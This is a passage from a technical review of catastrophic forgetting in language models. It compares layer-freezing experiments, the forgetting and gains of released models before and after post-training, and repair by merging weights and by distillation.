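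In the Korean column, freezing the whole output layer didn't help the two Pythia models, even though it stops the rare tokens' vectors from drifting. Raising $\epsilon$ removed about 30% of the models' forgetting. The simplest version of the theory can't explain this difference. Han and colleagues suggest that the freeze also blocked useful updates to the common tokens' vectors. This is plausible, but freezing the whole layer worked as well as raising $\epsilon$ when TinyLlama trained on ordinary Korean text, so those updates can't always be essential.

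The role of attention is also unsettled. Freezing it in Pythia-410M removed 43% of the forgetting caused by training on Korean instructions, more than raising $\epsilon$ did, and had almost no effect on learning. Han and colleagues didn't compare this with freezing an equal number of weights elsewhere. Freezing attention also changes the gradients that reach every other part of the network, so some of the benefit may come from smaller changes in the output layer.

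### Feed-forward layers and attention

Other experiments support the importance of the feed-forward layers when the output layer can't change. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, trained LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images, on five tasks in sequence, including identifying birds, counting objects and reading clocks. They kept the output layer and token vectors frozen and chose which other parts of the language model to train:

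| Part trained | Gain on each new task | Change on eight general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Feed-forward layers | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward layers, except the last matrix | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention layers | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Attention layers, except the last matrix | +14.9 | +0.2 |

A feed-forward layer in this model computes

$$W_{down}\left(\phi(W_{gate}x)\odot W_{up}x\right) ,$$

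where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The first two matrices detect patterns in the input, and $W_{down}$ writes the result into the features that later layers read. Freezing $W_{down}$ prevented most of the forgetting while hardly affecting the gain on new tasks. It also left two-thirds of the feed-forward weights free to change, so the number of trainable weights can't easily account for the difference.

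Zhu and colleagues think that changes to $W_{down}$ bias the model towards the kind of answer it was just trained to give. After training on counting, the model gave higher probabilities to number words when it described ordinary pictures, and this bias correlated strongly with forgetting. One description began by stating the number of photos in the picture. Freezing $W_{down}$ helped less in LLaVA-NeXT, where it roughly halved the drop in general benchmark scores but also reduced the gain on new tasks from 34.9 to 28.0 points.

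Training only attention may preserve old knowledge because it adds so little new knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training:

| Part trained | New facts learned | Other known facts retained |
|---|---|---|
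| All weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers | 1.0 | 93.1 |

When they trained all the weights on known facts alone, the model still answered 95.8% of the other known facts. Attention-only training preserved old facts much as leaving new facts out of the training data did. This makes attention-only training useful for teaching a model an answer format, but the result doesn't show that attention could store new facts without the same damage. Zhu and colleagues' tasks were mostly visual skills, which may be why attention-only training taught their model so much more.

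### Why studies point to different layers

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what could change in each experiment. Ramasesh and colleagues gave each group of photo classes its own output layer, so training on the second group couldn't alter the first group's output weights. They also used gradient descent with momentum, which doesn't rescale small gradients as Adam does. Zhu and colleagues froze the output layer in the comparison above, so all the forgetting had to come from other parts of the network. The drift that Han and colleagues describe could not have appeared in either experiment.

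The new data matter as well. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the old and new people shared the same possible answers, so the tokens in the old answers kept appearing during the new training. Korean text, by contrast, leaves most English tokens unused. When Han and colleagues froze the bottom six layers of Qwen during Korean training, forgetting rose by 2.5% and new learning fell by 11%. In OLMo-2-1B, with a little replay, the same freeze reduced forgetting by 11% but reduced new learning by nearly as much.

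These differences don't fully settle whether lower or higher layers matter more. Later layers compound changes made in earlier ones, so features may change most in the higher layers even when the cause is lower down. But resetting the lowest layers did little for Ramasesh and colleagues' image networks, so this compounding can't be the whole explanation in those networks.

Some layer comparisons are also too weak to show which layers carry the loss. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT still forgot a lot with 11 of its 12 layers frozen, and forgetting dropped sharply only once about 95% of its weights were frozen. The top layer may have been responsible, or the drop may simply reflect how few weights could still change, and the paper doesn't claim a single cause. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*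 (2026) favours training only the middle layers of OLMo2-13B with LoRA. It measures how much original ability the model keeps by its prediction error on two instruction benchmarks, where lower is better. On one of them, the error was 14.54 after training the middle layers and 14.70 after training all layers, a difference of about 1%.

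## Comparisons of released models before and after post-training

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose new tasks to study forgetting, but a company preparing a model for release wants to avoid it. After pretraining, its developers usually train the model in several further stages, together called post-training, to teach it to follow instructions, reason at length or specialise in a subject. Many companies publish the weights from before and after a stage, so outsiders can test both versions on the same questions.

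In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Bethge and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after post-training, on about 100 sub-benchmarks. They let most of the models write up to 32,768 tokens per answer and ran each test at least three times.

### Counting lost and gained answers

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), further pretraining left every model within 0.01 of its original average accuracy over 13 tasks. That could mean almost no forgetting, or a lot of forgetting offset by equal gains. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare answers question by question, counting a change from right to wrong as forgetting and the reverse as a gain.

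Guessing complicates both counts, because a lucky guess before training and an unlucky one afterwards look like forgetting. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. Guesses are wrong $k-1$ times out of $k$, so every $k-1$ wrong answers imply one lucky right answer. If accuracy is $a$ before training and $b$ after it, lucky guesses make up $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the first set of answers. The correction assumes that a share $1-b$ of these later turn wrong, which gives

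$$F_{true} = F - \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{k-1}, \qquad G_{true} = G - \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{k-1} .$$

Here $F$ and $G$ are the shares of all questions lost and gained, and negative results count as zero.

Take 1,000 questions with four options each. A model gets 800 right before training and 780 after it, having lost 100 and gained 80. Its average falls by only 2 points, although 180 answers changed between right and wrong. The 200 wrong answers at the start imply about 67 lucky ones, and 22% of those is about 15. Corrected forgetting is therefore about 8.5 points, and the corrected gain is about 6.5. (The paper's own example, a fall from 80% to 70% with 10 points of raw forgetting, gives 8 points by this formula, not the "about 6%" it states.)

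These are percentages of all the questions. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) divides by the number of answers that were right at the start, which would make the uncorrected loss in this example 12.5% instead of 10%.

The correction may be too small. If the model guesses on the same questions both times but makes a new guess each time, three-quarters of the 67 lucky answers would become wrong, not 22%. A model that stayed at 80% accuracy and learned and forgot nothing would then appear to have forgotten 3.7% of the questions. Real models seem to repeat many of their guesses, though. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that apparently changed little in training, lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. Harmon and colleagues also tried counting only questions on which two runs of the same model agreed, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

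### Losses and gains by stage

The table gives corrected forgetting and gains as percentages of all questions:

| Stage | Models | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 to 32 billion parameters | 6.4 to 8.0 | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3 to 32 billion | 6.7 to 8.5 | 8.2 to 11.0 |
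| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 to 32 billion | 8.4 to 13.0 | 7.4 to 9.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ and three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | 5.4 to 9.3 | 10.0 to 15.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 7 billion | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 and LIMO | 2.6 to 7.7 | 5.8 to 9.1 |
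| The same, much more data | INTELLECT-2 and three OpenThinker models | 1.3 to 12.6 | 1.4 to 9.7 |
| The same, code or mathematics only | OpenMath2 and two Nemotron code models | 14.9 to 28.8 | 4.2 to 6.7 |

Forgetting was below 10% in most cases, and models often gained more correct answers than they lost after instruction tuning and reasoning training. Further pretraining on one domain brought little benefit in others. Qwen2.5-Math lost correct answers on 20% of liberal arts questions, the largest loss in any subject from further pretraining.

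Gains were largest in mathematics. Instruction tuning raised the Qwen2.5 models' scores on multiple-choice mathematics by 16 to 19 points. QwQ and the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models gained 22 to 35 points there, and 49 to 55 points on problems that required a written answer.

The largest losses were usually in the categories labelled culture and knowledge. QwQ and the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models lost 16% to 29% of the culture questions and 12% to 20% of the knowledge questions. Llama 3.1 lost 25% and 21%, respectively, to instruction tuning. But these results are poor evidence of a general loss of cultural knowledge, because the culture category consists of only two tasks, on sports and film recommendations, and the knowledge category includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories.

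The prompts also differed between the two tests. Those for base models included worked examples, because base models otherwise tend to answer in the wrong format. Those for instruction-tuned models had written directions but no examples, which may have put the tuned models at a disadvantage on unusual tasks. On MMLU, the base models also had to answer without reasoning first, so some of the apparent gain in multiple-choice mathematics may come from letting the tuned models reason before answering.

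### Model size

Larger models usually lost less. Corrected forgetting after instruction tuning fell from 8.5% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 6.7% in the largest, although the largest started with more knowledge. As a share of each model's initial knowledge, the loss fell from about 17% to 9%. In the s1.1 models it fell from 12% at 7 billion parameters to 5% at 32 billion. Luo and colleagues found the opposite trend in smaller models fine-tuned on a task sequence.

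Guessing could explain part of the trend, since larger models give fewer lucky answers that the correction could miss. Developers may also have trained the larger models differently. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven released models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data using the same settings. They found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting.

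### What a wrong answer means

A released model can fail a question because it no longer follows the instructions for answering. Harmon and colleagues found code models that put the right answer inside a program, or gave a number when the test required a letter. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct sometimes produced random text in several languages. When the researchers used another language model instead of a simple pattern-matching program to read the answers, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct's apparent forgetting shrank, but the overall trends remained.

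OpenMath2 shows that the count can be misleading. After the model was trained on mathematics, its corrected score on multiple-choice mathematics fell from 30.5% to 15.0%, but its score on written-answer problems rose from 3.7% to 16.5%. It had clearly improved at mathematics, so it probably lost most of the multiple-choice points by failing to answer in the required form. Its loss of half the culture questions may have the same cause.

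Studies of factual recall also suggest that much of the knowledge survives. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared two differently trained versions of Qwen3-14B on 1,000 factual questions. Both versions recalled the answer to 843 questions and neither recalled it for 124, so they differed on only 33. In a second pair, from the Ministral family, only four questions were easy for one version and hard for the other. Facts that were already hard to retrieve changed in difficulty much more often.

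*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the same pair that showed a 10.8% loss in the larger comparison. The ten attention heads that contributed most to retrieving answers had almost identical effects in both versions, averaging 0.118 and 0.117. However, the study used only questions suitable for testing both models, so it could have left out facts that one of them had lost.

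Loss on ordinary text doesn't depend on answer format. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, measured it on web pages for 14 pairs of models. In the Qwen2.5 family at 7 billion parameters, the loss rose by 0.050 nats per token after instruction tuning, 0.135 after further training on code and 0.485 after further training on mathematics. The mathematics model did worst on both measures, so answer format can't be the only reason.

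Yang then tried to undo the damage by adding a fixed bonus or penalty to each common token's score and making all the predictions more or less confident. This recovered up to 36% of the added loss, with the largest shares in OLMo 2 models trained on preferences between pairs of answers. It recovered only about 1% in the mathematics models, so a fixed bias towards certain words doesn't explain their decline. Because the correction was the same for all text, it couldn't have reversed a shift that depended on the kind of question, as the shift in Palit and colleagues' transformers did. It also recovered 29% of the loss in a simulated model with random damage, so a successful correction doesn't identify the cause.

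General-knowledge tests can also miss damage. After legal training, a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters scored 0.4% higher on a harder version of MMLU, but 16.4% lower on tests in other languages. Thede and colleagues found that supervised training often made Llama and Gemma models refuse requests that lacked some detail. They count such changes as forgetting, although a shorter answer or a new refusal may reflect the style of the training data rather than a lost ability.

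### Mixing the old and new weights

Model merging averages the weights of two models. If a model forgot because training had carried it a little too far, mixing in some of its original weights might restore the old answers while keeping most of the new ability. Harmon and colleagues tried

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{pre} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{post}$$

with $\alpha$ at 0.2 and 0.8. The results depended heavily on how far training had moved the weights, measured as the length of the change divided by the length of the original weight vector.

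OpenThinker-7B had moved by only 1.8%. A mixture with 80% of the original weights did slightly better on MMLU than either model alone, losing 3.6% of the original's answers and gaining 4.6%. But this test left out the written-answer mathematics problems on which OpenThinker had improved most, so it doesn't show that the mixture kept the main benefit of the training.

OpenThinker3-7B's weights had moved by about 20%, and mixing them with the original model's weights made forgetting far worse. The two mixtures lost 26% and 34% of the original model's answers on MMLU, often because they repeated words without reaching an answer. OpenThinker3 had lost no more than about 10% in any category made up mainly of MMLU questions. If the loss on old tasks were a simple bowl with the original weights at the bottom, a mixture would always forget less than the fully trained model. The loss evidently does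 not have that shape over a change this large.

Distance alone also predicted forgetting poorly. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B had moved by 87% and s1.1 by 0.6%, yet the 7-billion-parameter versions forgot 7.6% and 7.7% of questions, respectively. They started from different models and learned from very different data, so this doesn't contradict experiments in which moving further on the same data causes more forgetting.

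Thede and colleagues got smoother results from a different merging method. Adding more of the original weights reduced forgetting, but it also reduced the improvement on legal tasks. Lowering the LoRA rank had the same effect.

### Losses between training stages

Comparing only the first and last versions of a model misses any damage that a later stage repaired. Some developers publish scores from the stages in between. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter model's scores on competition mathematics and coding fell during the last two stages, to 81.4% and 65.7%. The developers accepted this decline in exchange for broader abilities.

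The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained to make recommendations. The last stage of training, reinforcement learning on recommendations, lowered all seven scores on general tests when the model answered directly, one of them from 0.583 to 0.452. When the model reasoned before answering, the score on that same test fell only from 0.545 to 0.520, and four of the seven scores rose slightly. Most of the ability was therefore still available when the model reasoned first.

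Developers also use earlier versions of a model to repair later ones. In on-policy distillation, the current model writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token closer to the earlier version's. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report from NVIDIA, says the model's performance rose and fell during successive kinds of reinforcement learning. Some stages shortened its reasoning, which could hurt mathematics. Thirty steps of distillation from the version before reinforcement learning raised a competition score from 89.9% to 92.0%, matching that version's score. Reinforcement learning on mathematics reached 91.0% in 25 steps.

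*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) reports a larger fall and recovery in a model trained on Indian languages in three rounds. One measure was F1, the overlap between the words of an answer and those of the reference answer. It fell from 50.4 to 17.7 in the second round, then rose to 47.1 after 20 steps of distillation from the first-round model. Extra words lower F1 even when an answer contains the right information, so some of the fall may have come from longer answers.

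Quick repair suggests that the weights still held much of the ability, but distillation can't establish this because the earlier model supplies information about the right answers during training. The unrelated facts that Zheng and colleagues used to retrain their models don't supply that information.

Yang also reports results for each stage of OLMo 2 7B's post-training. Loss on web text was 0.165 nats above the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 0.329 after preference training, and 0.354 after reinforcement learning. The increase during preference training partly reflected overconfidence, since the fixed correction removed a third of the total increase up to that point.

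### Why released models appear to forget less

These losses are much smaller than the worst ones in benchmark sequences, such as the fall from 43% to 2% in school mathematics on TRACE. The way the models were tested explains some of the difference. Harmon and colleagues took care to get answers in a form they could score. When they gave base code models the same chat prompts as instruction-tuned models, they saw much larger apparent losses, most of which disappeared once the prompts included examples.

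The training data probably matter too, because post-training usually mixes many more kinds of question than a TRACE task does. Three heavily trained reasoning models started from the same version of Qwen2.5 7B. The one trained only on code lost 17.7% of the questions, while the two OpenThinker models, trained on broader data, lost 12.6% and 8.4%. This suggests that broader data reduce forgetting, but the models also differed in the amount and quality of their data, and the code model's answers were hard to score.

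Thede and colleagues tested breadth more directly, keeping the models, training settings and amount of data the same. Replacing their mixture of legal and general examples with general instructions had no consistent effect on forgetting, helping some abilities and harming others. Both datasets were varied, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from training on more than one narrow task.

Released models post-trained on small datasets consistently forgot little, while those post-trained on large ones varied widely. Supervised and reinforcement learning caused similar amounts of forgetting in the released models, but reinforcement learning caused less in controlled experiments, including those in *Retaining by Doing*. The released models differ in their data and starting points, which could easily hide such an effect.

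Replay and well-chosen learning rates are also plausible reasons for the milder losses, because both helped in controlled sequences. Harmon and colleagues' comparison can't test either explanation, because it doesn't vary replay or learning rate while holding the rest of the training fixed. It also can't test whether fewer abrupt changes of task protect a model. NVIDIA's developers changed tasks repeatedly, but they ordered the stages to reduce interference and added distillation to repair the damage.

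Developers choose which training stages go into a released model, so published models look better than a typical training run. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further supervised training on the preferred answers from its preference data lowered every score reported for that experiment. Preference training on the same data improved the model and was used instead. A comparison of released versions leaves out the failed stage, so it can't show how often ordinary fine-tuning causes severe forgetting.
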